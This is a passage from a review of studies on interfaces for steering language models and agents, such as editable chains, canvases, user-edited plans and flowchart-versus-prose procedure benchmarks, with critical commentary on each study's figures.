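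Two writing instructors then scored the drafts on six qualities from 1 to 10, without knowing which tool had produced them. Although VISAR is designed for organising arguments, its drafts scored lowest for logic and organisation, averaging 5.2 against 6.9 for the plain editor and 6.8 for the editor with the simple link. The differences on the other five qualities were not significant. The instructors found plenty of specific material in VISAR's drafts, but also repetition, contradictions and missing transitions, and one compared a draft to "a series of mini-essays".

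This looks like the problem with Morris again. When VISAR drafts a passage, it gives the model the content of the box above but doesn't account for the transitions between neighbouring points. A faulty feature may have added to the disorder, since paragraphs sometimes stayed in their old order after a student rearranged the boxes.

The result deserves some caution because the students' main task was to make an outline, and nobody scored the outlines. They didn't have to finish a draft, and Zhang and colleagues intended the generated passages as rough prototypes. The reported statistics also imply that the analysis treated the two instructors' scores for each draft as independent observations, which gives 24 data points from 12 students and makes the finding look firmer than it is. Still, a gap of more than a point and a half is hard to dismiss, and the scores give no sign that VISAR's drafts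 were better in any other respect.

The students and the instructors may both have been right, because the students were judging help with a plan and the instructors were judging prose that the software had generated from it in pieces. The software could instead let people edit the tree and then send the whole outline to the model in a single request, much as Low-code LLM does with its flowchart. The model could then write transitions and avoid repeating itself, but a small change to the outline might change the whole essay.

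Writers can add structure without making the prose worse. *Narrative Keyframing for Generative Creative Writing* (Zhang and Davis, 2026) borrows an idea from animation, where an artist draws the important moments and an assistant or a computer fills in the frames between them. Users specify a story's main events and how each character has changed by each one, perhaps from self-doubt to confidence, and the model writes what happens in between. In an assessment combining automatic measures with expert judgments, the resulting stories had higher overall quality and richer characters than those from a standard language-model baseline. In a separate study of 12 people, writers found the method more controllable.

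### A graph or a chat for inventing characters

Most people now use language models through a chat rather than a single text box, so *Do Conversational Interfaces Limit Creativity?* (Sood, Llano and McCormack, 2025) compared a chat with a graph of connected prompts. Earlier chains left little room to explore because their operations were predefined, so each box in this graph could hold any prompt the user liked. Eight people described characters, such as a librarian searching for her missing brother, or invented communities in a rainforest or the Arctic. Each used both interfaces, on different versions of the same kind of task.

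One participant, who had never used an AI language model before, could not use the graph at all and gave it the lowest possible ratings. The averages depend heavily on whether this person counts (all scales run from 1 to 5, and higher is better):

| Rating | Graph, all 8 | Chat, all 8 | Graph, without this person | Chat, without this person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 3.63 | 3.75 | 4.00 | 3.57 |
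| Influence on the answer | 4.25 | 4.25 | 4.71 | 4.14 |
| Ease of use | 2.88 | 4.13 | 3.14 | 4.00 |
| Collaboration | 3.38 | 3.50 | 3.71 | 3.43 |

Sood and colleagues emphasise the right-hand side of the table, where the graph scores better on everything except ease of use. This is a fair way to judge whether a graph appeals to people who can work with one, but a poor way to judge whether it is better for writers in general, because being unable to use a tool is about the worst result a writer can have with it. With only eight participants, none of the differences is statistically significant.

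The graph was probably easier to start using than it would be in ordinary use, because the researchers supplied a template for each task. But they also helped the chat. Their first choice of model worked in the graph but lost track of conversations over several turns, so they replaced it in both interfaces with a similar model that could follow them. Each box in a graph receives only the text that the user has connected to it, which suits a small model that handles long conversations poorly. This advantage should matter less as models get better at following long chats.

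Several participants wrote that the graph gave them more ideas or helped them follow their own thinking, and one felt that the chat "was taking over the process". Another found the chat's answers better and more detailed. The questionnaire had no direct question about control. Nobody rated the characters and communities participants created, so the study provides no evidence that the graph improves the writing.

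### Does it hold with newer models?

The most careful comparison of a canvas with a chat concerns charts instead of prose. In *VisCanvas* (Ueno, Danzy and colleagues, 2026), 20 graduate students in computer science explored data about Spotify songs in one session and about social media and mental health in another. They asked the model for charts in plain English and had 20 minutes to record at least four findings. In one interface, each chart was a box on a canvas, and students could branch off from it, copy it or merge it with another. In the other, the charts appeared in an ordinary chat. Both interfaces had the same chart-editing tools and the same system for suggesting next steps, so the main difference was the layout.

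The students used gpt-4.1-nano and gpt-5-nano, two small OpenAI models. Both are much newer than LaMDA, but by late 2026 they were far behind the best models.

This study did not clearly reproduce the large difference in felt control from 2022. Students rated the two interfaces almost equally for ease of completing the task (6.0 for the canvas and 6.05 for the chat, out of 7) and for confidence in the thoroughness of their analysis (5.8 and 5.75). Mental effort and frustration did not differ significantly either, but the canvas scored significantly higher for pursuing several directions in parallel. Unlike the people who tried the creative-writing graph, these students didn't find the diagram harder, but they were computer scientists, mostly with plenty of experience of language models and data analysis.

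The layout did affect how students worked. Eight followed a single line of inquiry in the chat, compared with one on the canvas, where most explorations contained branches. Ueno and colleagues describe this as more diverse interaction with the data, which seems true of the paths students took but not of how much they explored. Students made about nine charts on the canvas and eight in the chat, and examined 7.9 combinations of variables on the canvas and 8.4 in the chat. Neither difference was significant. Of the 91 branches that led to a chart, 37 began with a suggestion from the model, and only two came from merging two charts, which is hard to do in a chat.

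The researchers did not assess whether the students' findings were correct or interesting. They checked the models' output only by testing whether each chart specification ran without an error. About 96% did, but a specification can run and still produce a chart that shows the wrong thing. All 20 students made the required four charts with both interfaces, so the task was too easy to reveal a difference in success.

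Of these comparisons, only *AI Chains* found that the same people both felt more in control and produced work that blinded judges preferred. VISAR received favourable ratings from users but lower scores for organisation, and the two studies comparing graphs with chats didn't measure quality. Designers who want better text therefore need to have someone read it, and can't rely on users' enthusiasm for a diagram.

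### When the writer doesn't yet know what to write

Users seem to disagree about whether diagrams suit open-ended work. In the study of chains, three people said they preferred the text box for trying things out, and one would explore there first and switch to the chain once the goal was clear. But 14 of the 20 students who made charts preferred the canvas for open-ended exploration. For answering a specific question, ten preferred the chat and eight the canvas.

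This is probably because the diagrams served different purposes. The chain was a procedure that already existed when the user began, so it was most useful to someone who already wanted its output. The canvas started almost empty and became a record of what the user had tried. A record makes it easier to go back and take another path, and it doesn't determine the next step.

A fixed procedure can help or get in the way, depending on the purpose. While making flashcards in the text box, one participant became intrigued by a sentence the model wrote about a suspicious man and started prompting the model for a story. Five of the 20 participants strayed from the task like this and needed reminders to return to it. The chain largely prevented such detours. That helps someone preparing for a trip to Paris, but a novelist might want to pursue the story.

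Working in small pieces may also explain why writers can feel in control of a text that doesn't hold together. *PromptCanvas*, a 2025 system that gives writers adjustable widgets for parts of a prompt, isn't a flowchart, but like a chain it works in small pieces. In a lab study with 18 people, one participant felt the story was their own because the widgets wrote only a little at a time. Small pieces leave more decisions to the writer, who also has to notice when a character's views change from one piece to the next.

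With growing diagrams, it can be hard to tell what the model will take into account. In a chat, the model uses roughly everything above, but what it uses is less obvious when a conversation splits into branches. Participants in *Conversations in Space* (2026) reported a strong sense of agency with a branching canvas, but were sometimes unsure which earlier messages a new branch had inherited. This reduced their confidence even when the software was working correctly. They found a linear chat useful for quick rounds of revision. A related problem in VisCanvas is that changing an early prompt automatically updates every chart that depends on it, so users who want to keep the old version have to remember to copy it first.

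Finally, a diagram can only show the kinds of connection its designers provided for. VISAR supports trees, in which each point sits under one other point. One student complained that this didn't help with linking or comparing two aspects of the outline. An essay about compulsory courses might depend on such a comparison, for example if a broad education takes time away from preparing for a career. A student could still write the comparison in the text editor, but it would have no natural place in the tree.

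## What happens when ordinary users edit the model's plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested what happens when a model drafts a plan and a person corrects it, as users do with the Planning LLM's charts. The study used everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm or exchanging currency, where the user either gets what they asked for or doesn't. This makes it easier to tell whether an edit was a mistake than it would be with an essay, which can be good in many ways. Users' edits fixed a few bad plans but made some good ones worse.

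The experiment had 248 participants from the crowdsourcing site Prolific, far more than any user study described so far. They worked with an agent, a model that acts by calling other software. The agent ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, as Low-code LLM did, and acted only in a simulation, so it moved no real money.

### The plan editor and the four groups

Each plan was a numbered list with up to three levels. In one task, a bank customer wants to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The model's draft, shortened, was this:

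- 1 Log in to the account
- 2 Conduct the foreign exchange transactions
  - 2.1 Buy euros
  - 2.2 Sell US dollars

Participants could add a step, delete one, rewrite its text or split it in two. A button also showed them the actions available to the agent. The agent carried out each top-level step as exactly one action, as the tutorial explained. Step 2 contained two transactions, so the agent bought the euros but never sold the dollars. The user had to split step 2 to fix the plan.

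About half of the participants could edit the plans, and the rest had to accept them. In each half, some people supervised the agent and could approve each action, give feedback or choose a different action, while the agent ran automatically for the others. This made four groups of 60 to 64 people. Everyone did all six tasks, three with a flawed draft plan and three with a correct one.

The researchers scored each plan from 1 to 5. A plan got 1 if it left out part of the request, and 2 if it covered everything but broke the format, as the currency plan did. It got 3 if a step would lead to the wrong kind of action, 4 if a detail was missing or wrong, and 5 if it was complete. They also measured execution accuracy, the share of tasks that ended with the right result. Harmless extra actions, such as another search for flights, did not lower this accuracy.

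### A few repairs and more damage

| Task | Flaw in the draft | Quality of draft | Quality after editing | Right result: no user involvement | Edited only | Supervised only | Edited and supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Two transactions in one step | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | No step to look up the full card number | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
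| TV repair | An unnecessary last step | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarms | None | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Flights | None | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | None | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Editing significantly improved only the currency plan. Its average score rose from 2.0 to about 2.3, probably because a few people repaired the plan completely and most did not repair it at all. If one person in ten raises a plan from 2 to 5 and the others leave it unchanged, the average is 2.3. The accuracy figures fit this explanation, since about 14 of the 121 people who could edit the plan ended up with both transactions, and nobody did without editing. People who only supervised the agent could see that it had skipped the sale, but they could not add a step.

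In the alarm task, by contrast, editing made the results worse. The user wants an alarm at 7:30 every weekday morning, except on Thursday, when it should ring at 8:00 in the evening. The draft plan was correct, and the agent set the alarms correctly 95% of the time without user involvement, but only 75% of the time after users edited the plan. Users may have made needless corrections because the plan's first line is "Set the alarm for every day", while the line below it gives Monday to Friday. Editing also significantly lowered the quality of the other two perfect plans and the TV repair plan, but did not significantly affect their results.

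Across all tasks, participants deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times, although only the TV repair draft had a step that needed to be deleted. People also delete steps when they rearrange a plan, but some participants complained that the plans were too detailed, and they may have deleted steps that the agent needed.

The damage may be slightly larger than measured, because the researchers excluded four people who had produced more than three low-quality plans. But participants earned a bonus of only five pence for each perfect plan and each correct result, and someone exchanging their own money might read more carefully.

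Even a perfect plan doesn't guarantee a good result. For the trip to Japan, for example, the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and supervision raised the success rate only from 6% to 23%. In all, participants began the execution stage with a perfect plan 717 times, and about a third of these attempts failed. In nearly all of these failures, the agent had filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action. Cai and colleagues did not list this kind of failure among the problems they reported for Low-code LLM.

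*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide for software developers, draws on this experiment to recommend automatic planning with user supervision during execution. The averages give this advice little support. People who only supervised got the right result 53% of the time, compared with 54% when users did nothing. He and colleagues also conclude that supervision helps more consistently than editing, but it significantly improved the results in only one task, the trip to Japan. The guide recommends that an expert approve the plan in the riskiest cases. This may be good advice, but the experiment didn't test it, because the participants were not experts.

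### Why the flaws escaped notice

After the planning stage of each task, participants said whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome. Their trust counted as calibrated if they trusted a perfect plan or distrusted a flawed one. Average calibrated trust was 50% or 51% in all four groups. Half of the drafts were flawed, so someone who trusted every draft without reading it would also have scored 50%. For tasks with flawed drafts, the figure was between 3% and 27%.

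The measure is a little too strict because it counts the credit card plan as flawed, even though the agent got the right result from it 78% of the time without help. Trusting that plan was not unreasonable. The currency plan is a better test because it could never work without a repair, and 80% to 89% of the people who had to accept it as it was trusted it.

He and colleagues think the plans were too plausible. They were tidy and logical and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". The currency plan mentions both transactions, so a person checking it against the request would find nothing missing. The credit card plan lacks a step, but nothing on the screen marks the gap. The unnecessary step in the TV repair plan sends the customer the reservation number, which sounds like good service and is a flaw only because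 the agent had no action for it.

To find these errors, people had to understand how the agent worked, and knowing about banking or television repairs helped little. Experts might therefore do better with plans in their own field, where they can recognise a mistake in the content. The tasks also had answers fixed in advance, so the experiment doesn't show that edits are harmful when they express a preference the model couldn't have known. In Low-code LLM, for example, a user may edit a chart to choose which arguments an essay should make.

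People who edited the plans reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration. They were also less confident in the plans but no better at telling good ones from bad, so their doubts didn't help them decide which plans to change.

Software could have caught some of the flaws by warning the user when a step calls for two actions, or for none that the agent can perform. He and colleagues suggest showing beside each step the action the agent would take, while the user is still editing. For the currency plan, the user would have seen one purchase where they expected a purchase and a sale.

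### Data analysts and editable assumptions

Expertise helps, but it doesn't solve the problem. For *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) recruited 18 people who regularly analysed data with Python. The researchers designed six tasks, each of which the AI, GPT-4 Turbo, failed without help in all ten trial runs on each system. One task asks for the five best-rated Nivea products, but the data contain several Nivea sub-brands, and the ratings need cleaning before a program can rank them.

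Each participant did two tasks with each of three systems. The conversational system listed its assumptions and wrote the code, and the user could change the result only by sending another message. Another system worked through the analysis one step at a time, with editable assumptions and code for each step. The third divided the whole task into assumptions about the data, a plan and the code, and users could edit each phase before going on to the next.

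| Measure | Conversation | Editable steps | Editable phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks not completed, out of 36 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Times a user declared a task finished with errors remaining | 13 | 8 | 10 |
| Average time | 9 minutes | 10 minutes | 11 minutes |

Participants felt significantly more in control with both editable systems, as Wu and colleagues' participants had with chains. They also found it easier to check the AI's work and to intervene when it went wrong. But errors and time did not differ significantly, and failures were too rare to compare. Kazemitabaar and colleagues acknowledge that their participants reported perceived control, and that later studies should measure actual control.

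Participants eventually completed 101 of the 108 tasks, but a researcher checked their answer whenever they said they had finished and gave them up to two hints if necessary. Without this help, they would have stopped with a wrong answer 31 times, even though they had been told that they were responsible for finding the AI's mistakes. This happened 13 times in the conversation and 8 times with editable steps. A reduction of that size would be valuable, but with 18 participants it could easily be chance.

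The system with editable phases showed statistics about the data next to the assumptions. In a task about Korean dramas, one participant saw that some had the genre "Unknown" and immediately changed the assumption about genres. Without the statistics, the assumption might have looked reasonable. But the extra information also had a drawback, since participants found this system significantly more overwhelming than the conversation.

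Edits didn't always work. The model sometimes ignored a changed assumption, and a change near the top made the system regenerate everything below it, erasing any edits there. Some participants avoided certain changes for this reason. Others wanted to see a result before deciding what to correct. In the experiment with everyday tasks, one participant suggested testing a plan and then revising it, which that software didn't allow.

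### When the draft is better than the user's own work

It makes sense for users to leave a good draft alone. *ChainBuddy* (Zhang and Arawjo, 2025) describes an assistant for ChainForge, a visual editor for testing prompts and models. The user explains a goal and can answer a few questions about it. The assistant then builds a working pipeline of connected boxes that hold sample inputs, prompts and tests of the output.

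Twelve people, mostly from computer science and engineering, each built two pipelines, one with the assistant and one without. Experts who didn't know which pipelines were which gave the assisted ones significantly higher scores. One task was to build a pipeline for finding the best prompt to make emails sound more professional, which meant comparing prompts. Only one of the assisted pipelines for this task failed to compare two prompts, while two-thirds of the unassisted ones did.

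Participants also found the work less demanding with ChainBuddy, whereas editing plans had made the everyday tasks more demanding. ChainBuddy saved people from building a pipeline from scratch, while the plan editor added work that people could have avoided by accepting the plan.

Yet participants rated their own success about the same with and without the assistant. Zhang and Arawjo compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who lack skill in a field overestimate the quality of their work. The study is too small to show that the ratings were equal, but the experts saw a large difference that the participants apparently missed.

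Most of the improvement seems to have come from the draft rather than from users' corrections. Eight people made only minimal edits, changing some inputs but keeping the structure. In a separate test without users, experts rated the assistant's pipelines 4.1 out of 5 on average. Only one assisted pipeline failed to compare prompts, and the participant did not find and fix the mistake.

A single case can't show how often people miss such errors, but it fits the other results. Someone who doesn't notice that their own pipeline lacks a comparison will probably not notice when a draft lacks one. Over-reliance is hard to detect because, as long as the drafts are good, users who check them carefully get the same results as users who accept anything. Drafts may also shape later work. Two participants reused the assistant's structure when they were free to try their own ideas.

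### When is it worth asking people to edit?

The benefit of editing depends on how often the drafts are wrong. Suppose a share q of drafts are flawed, and editing turns a failure into a success with probability r when the draft is flawed and a success into a failure with probability d when it is good. Editing then improves the overall success rate only if qr > (1 − q)d, which means q > d/(r + d).

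With automatic execution, editing raised accuracy by 10 percentage points in the currency task and lowered it by 20 points in the alarm task. If editing typically improved flawed drafts and harmed sound ones by these amounts, it would be worthwhile only if more than two-thirds of the drafts were flawed. With supervised execution, the gain was 13 points and the loss 7, so the threshold would be about 35%. These thresholds are only illustrations because they come from the two tasks with the clearest effects. They also treat all errors as equally serious, though a missed currency sale may do far more harm than a missed alarm.

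Models in late 2026 are much better than gpt-3.5-turbo and should produce fewer flawed plans. This weakens the case for asking everyone to edit every plan, unless people also get better at finding the remaining errors. An edit button lets people fix the errors they notice but doesn't help them notice more, and being invited to edit may make them think something needs changing.

A flowchart may not be the best way to show people where an error is. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to judge a web-browsing agent's answers. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's work, 52% when they saw a text that linked to evidence, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format came with different tasks, which may explain some of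 the difference. Participants couldn't edit anything, and the flowcharts showed finished work rather than a plan.

People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable. For instance, comparing ticket prices with the price of an annual pass is a sensible way to work out a family's savings at an aquarium. But the answer can be wrong if the agent couldn't find the child's price and guessed it, as it often did in an earlier part of the research. A flowchart of the process would still look reasonable, but a list of assumptions could reveal the guess.

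Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the list with the agent's full record in a new interface and tested it on 12 other people. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new interface and 73% with the ordinary record, which is not a meaningful difference. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The researchers suspect that the green ticks next to completed requirements made people too confident.

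*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to editing a real flowchart. Thirteen people at an industrial research laboratory received plans drawn as boxes and arrows, which could contain errors. They could run a single box and inspect its output, so they could judge the plan by more than its appearance. Ten preferred to review the plan thoroughly before running it. But as a session went on, participants trusted the AI's editing help more and checked results less carefully, which the researchers attribute partly to fatigue.

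Participants produced slightly better plans with the basic tools than with a version that also let them ask the model to revise a selected part of the plan. A separate test without users suggests one reason. The researchers damaged correct plans for maths problems and then told the model exactly how to repair them. When the model rewrote the whole plan, 84% of the repaired plans gave the right answer. This fell to 66% when it rewrote only the selected boxes but could see the rest of the plan, and to 55% when it could see only the selected boxes. The new part may no longer fit the rest, as with an edit to one step of a chain. Even a user who has found the error and described it correctly can't be sure the model will fix it.

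None of the six everyday plans contained a branch condition. The data analyses ran from one step to the next, and the arrows in ChainBuddy and in the 2026 plans showed where data went, not which of several steps to take. Branches would probably make a draft harder to check by testing, because each test follows only one path. The shop's refund procedure has three paths: a refund, a referral for a late request, and a referral for too large an order. If a draft wrongly refunded late requests, a test with a small order delivered last week would still give the right result.

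## Whether models follow text, code or flowcharts best

Even after a user fixes a plan, the result can be bad if the model doesn't follow it. Writing the same plan in a different notation might help. *FlowBench* (Xiao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested this by giving models the same procedures as prose, code and flowcharts. Flowcharts had a clear lead when a model had to choose a single next step, but not when it had to complete a whole conversation.

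FlowBench covers 51 tasks, such as booking a flight, paying a gas bill or claiming an expense. The researchers wrote each procedure as prose, using sources such as WikiHow. GPT-4 then converted the prose into code and a flowchart, and people checked that the versions agreed.

### One procedure in three notations

Here is a much shortened version of the flight-booking procedure in prose:

> Ask for the flight number and call checkAvailability. If the flight is available, ask for the customer's name and ID number and call reserveFlight. If not, ask whether the customer wants a different flight. If so, start again. Otherwise, say goodbye.

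As code in the style of Python, a common programming language:

```
while True:
    flight = ask_flight_number()
    if check_availability(flight):
        reserve_flight(flight, ask_name_and_id())
        break
    if not wants_different_flight():
        say_goodbye()
        break
```

And as a flowchart:

```
flowchart TD
A[Ask for the flight number and call checkAvailability]
A --Available--> B[Ask for name and ID number and call reserveFlight]
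A --Unavailable--> C[Ask if the customer wants a different flight]
C --Yes--> A
C --No--> D[Say goodbye]
```

The flowcharts in FlowBench are written in Mermaid, a text notation that software can turn into boxes and arrows. The model reads only the text, so the results don't show how well a model would follow a drawing. FlowBench tested all three formats with in-context execution, so the model had to keep track of the current step itself.

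The versions should differ only in format, but those in the paper's full flight-booking example also differ slightly in content. The prose and the flowchart use the real names of the two booking tools, while the code spells them differently. After a successful booking, a customer who wants another flight goes back to the question about name and ID number in the prose and the flowchart, but to the flight number in the code. The code's route makes more sense, since the new flight may be full. The models also received a separate list of tools with the correct names, so the spelling may have done little harm. Still, if other procedures contain similar slips, part of the measured difference between formats comes from differences in content.

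### Choosing the next step

In the simpler test, the researchers took a correct conversation, stopped it before each of the assistant's turns and had the model choose what to do next. The main score covers tool calls, such as a request to the airline's system to reserve a seat. A call counts as correct only if the model picks the right tool and fills in every required detail accurately.

Precision (P) is the share of the model's calls that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of the required calls that it makes. The F1 score combines them as 2PR/(P + R). Suppose a booking requires both tools, and the model reserves the right flight without checking availability. Its precision is 100% and its recall is 50%, so its F1 score is 67%.

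The table shows the F1 scores. In the "one procedure" rows, the model received only the procedure it needed. In the "several" rows, it received all the procedures for its role, such as flight search and flight booking, and had to switch between them.

| Model | Procedures in prompt | No workflow | Prose | Code | Flowchart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | One | 66.3 | 69.1 | 69.0 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4o | Several | 55.4 | 59.9 | 58.2 | 63.7 |
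| GPT-4 Turbo | One | 59.1 | 62.9 | 67.0 | 73.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Several | 49.2 | 51.1 | 51.4 | 62.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | One | 55.0 | 59.8 | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Several | 47.2 | 51.0 | 50.2 | 55.6 |

The flowchart ranks first in every row. With one procedure, GPT-4 Turbo was more accurate using a flowchart than the stronger GPT-4o was using prose. GPT-4o gained 6.4 points when a flowchart replaced the prose, more than twice what it gained from prose over no procedure. Even without a procedure, the models could guess much of an ordinary booking from the tool descriptions.

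GPT-4 also scored each reply out of 10 for correctness, helpfulness and how human it sounded, and the three formats scored within 0.16 points of each other for every model. GPT-4o's replies with one procedure scored 8.22 for prose, 8.30 for code and 8.38 for a flowchart. A customer, or anyone else who compares the formats by reading the replies, could easily miss that the assistant makes more wrong calls with one of them.

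Xiao and colleagues suspect that flowcharts make it easier for a model to find the current step. GPT-4o chose the right node of the flowchart 92.5% of the time with one procedure and 84.0% with several, compared with 77.9% and 57.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. These figures can't be compared with results for prose, which has no nodes, so the explanation remains a guess.

### Getting through a whole conversation

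In the harder test, the model talked to a simulated customer played by GPT-4 and had to live with its own earlier mistakes. An LLM judge then decided whether the customer had achieved every goal. These are the percentages of fully successful conversations:

| Model | Procedures in prompt | No workflow | Prose | Code | Flowchart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | One | 35.1 | 41.7 | 43.2 | 42.7 |
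| GPT-4o | Several | 34.2 | 40.9 | 38.2 | 40.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | One | 31.9 | 41.5 | 37.8 | 40.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Several | 31.1 | 36.8 | 37.3 | 39.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | One | 29.8 | 37.0 | 31.3 | 34.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Several | 22.4 | 25.2 | 24.1 | 24.7 |

Prose now comes first in four of the six rows, and code and the flowchart each come first in one. Prose and the flowchart are never more than 2.6 points apart. With at most 335 conversations for each row, gaps of this size could easily be due to chance. The flowchart kept a small lead in tool calls in most rows, but its advantage over prose for GPT-4o with one procedure shrank from 6.4 points to 1.1.

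Xiao and colleagues conclude that flowcharts offer the best trade-off between performance, adaptability and ease of use. Their evidence on performance comes mostly from the single-step test. They argue that people without programming experience can edit a flowchart more easily than code or a long document, but they didn't test this with users.

A model also sorted GPT-4 Turbo's failures by cause. For one procedure, skipped steps accounted for 52% of failures with prose and 57% with a flowchart, while steps in the wrong order accounted for 3.3% with prose and 0.9% with a flowchart. So the flowchart seems to have helped mainly with ordering mistakes, which were already rare.

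GPT-4 Turbo did best when the prompt contained all three versions. It succeeded in 45.3% of conversations that involved one procedure, compared with 41.5% for prose, the best single format. But keeping three versions makes the instructions harder to edit safely. To change the refund period, the shop owner would have to correct all three, unless software generated two of them from the third.

### FlowAgent and its procedure language

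*FlowAgent* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested the three formats again and added its own system. It used the same instructions to the model and the same version of GPT-4o as FlowBench, but different procedures: six from real businesses, 24 from a collection of dialogues called STAR and 26 from another, SGD.

Their Procedure Description Language combines a list of actions with a procedure written partly in code and partly in ordinary language. Each action has preconditions, which are other actions that must come first. For a hospital appointment, the list looks roughly like this:

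```
check_hospital         needs: nothing
check_department       needs: check_hospital
query_appointment      needs: check_department
register_appointment   needs: query_appointment
```

A program outside the model uses the list to check the model's actions. Before the model acts, one controller shows it which actions are not yet available. After the model proposes an action, another controller can reject it, give a reason and let the model try again. For instance, if a patient says "Just tell me the result of the appointment" before the model has booked anything, the controller stops the model from announcing an appointment that doesn't exist. The model still reads the whole procedure and chooses each action itself, so the program has less control than a full orchestrator.

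A precondition of this kind checks that a step has happened, but not its result. In the refund procedure, it could stop the assistant from paying before checking the delivery date, but not from paying after finding that the parcel had arrived 40 days ago. Preventing that would require a check on the branch condition itself.

Shi and colleagues measured compliance and flexibility separately. For compliance, simulated users kept to the procedure. For flexibility, they left it by changing their minds, jumping between steps or answering a question with something irrelevant. GPT-4o had these success rates, in percent:

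| Procedures | Users | Prose | Code | Flowchart | FlowAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | Keep to the workflow | 62.5 | 57.3 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Business | Leave the workflow | 18.0 | 16.2 | 18.2 | 32.0 |
| STAR | Keep to the workflow | 40.2 | 38.3 | 33.4 | 42.8 |
| STAR | Leave the workflow | 4.6 | 2.1 | 5.2 | 10.2 |
| SGD | Keep to the workflow | 34.6 | 29.2 | 30.9 | 32.8 |
| SGD | Leave the workflow | 3.3 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 7.2 |

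When users kept to the workflow, prose scored higher than the flowchart on all three sets of procedures. With Qwen2-72B, an open-weight model, the better format depended on the set of procedures. The flowchart scored 28.8% on SGD, against 13.5% for prose, but only 9.2% on STAR, against 16.7% for prose.

FlowAgent had the best result in five of the six rows. It roughly doubled the success rate with users who left the workflow, which is perhaps surprising for a system that restricts the model's moves. A program that tracks which steps are done probably helps when a conversation jumps around. But most of these conversations still failed, and FlowAgent's success rate fell by more than half on every set when users left the workflow. Shi and colleagues call its decline slight, which is fair for the share of goals completed in the business procedures, where the drop was from 85% to 75%.

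The controllers explain at least part of the improvement. In a separate test with users who left the workflow, removing both kinds of controller but keeping the procedure language lowered success on the business procedures from 57% to 44%. The 57% doesn't match the 32% in the main test, so only the comparison within this test is informative. Nobody tested the controllers with a procedure written in prose, so it isn't clear whether the new language itself helps.

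### Workflows that a model writes

Code did poorly in both studies of conversations, but Xue, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *ComfyBench*, found it the best format for having models build workflows for ComfyUI, a program in which users make images and videos by connecting boxes. One box might load a picture and the next remove its background. GPT-4o received example workflows and wrote new ones in one of three formats: code, a list of elements, or JSON, the structured data format in which ComfyUI stores its workflows.

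GPT-4o produced a workflow that ran without errors for 101 of 200 tasks with code, 74 with JSON and 73 with the list. It met the task's requirements in 53 cases with code, 41 with JSON and 37 with the list. Code's advantage came from the easier tasks. On the 40 tasks that required the most creativity, GPT-4o solved three with code, three with JSON and four with the list.

These results don't contradict FlowBench's. Xue and colleagues left out the drawn flow graph because they considered it unsuitable for language models, and they didn't test Mermaid or prose. Their task is also different, since the model writes the workflow and ComfyUI runs it. Models have seen a lot of code in training, which should help them write it correctly, but reading a procedure and applying it when a customer changes the subject requires other abilities.

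The arrows also mean different things. In ComfyUI, as in ChainBuddy, they show where data goes, and code is well suited to passing one function's result to another. In the flight procedure, an arrow may depend on what a customer wants, and that condition is easier to express in ordinary words.

Code may also help because it can include the exact commands that the surrounding software accepts. *Skill-as-Pseudocode* (2026), a paper on the written instructions that agents keep for recurring tasks, gives this as one reason to replace prose with a simplified form of code. But a paragraph can include those commands too, so this is as much an argument for precise content as for code.

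### Newer models and benchmarks

Later benchmarks put more emphasis on whether a model follows the procedure. *SOPBench* (2025) criticises earlier benchmarks for mainly measuring whether the model completes the task. SOP stands for standard operating procedure, an organisation's written rules for doing a job. A loan assistant that approves a good applicant without assessing the risk has completed its task but broken the procedure.

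*Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives a conversation an adherence score of zero if the model omits, adds or misplaces any tool call. Otherwise, the score is the share of details that the model filled in correctly. GPT-4o, given the whole procedure in one prompt as if-then statements, averaged 0.87 when everything went to plan, 0.51 when a tool failed and 0.31 when the customer lacked a required piece of information. The model often carried on when it should have stopped. If a procedure has no branch for such cases, as with the shop's refund table, rewriting it in another notation won't add one.

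None of these newer benchmarks repeats FlowBench's comparison with the best models of late 2026. The nearest evidence comes from Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuide*, who used GPT 5.4, a 2026 model from OpenAI. They turned customer-service policies into workflow graphs and put the graphs in the model's prompt. A task counted as solved only if the model succeeded in all four attempts. These are the numbers of tasks solved:

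| Policy | Ordinary prompt | Workflow graph in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Airline (50 tasks) | 23 | 24 |
| Retail (40 tasks) | 23 | 14 |
| Telecom (40 tasks) | 10 | 13 |

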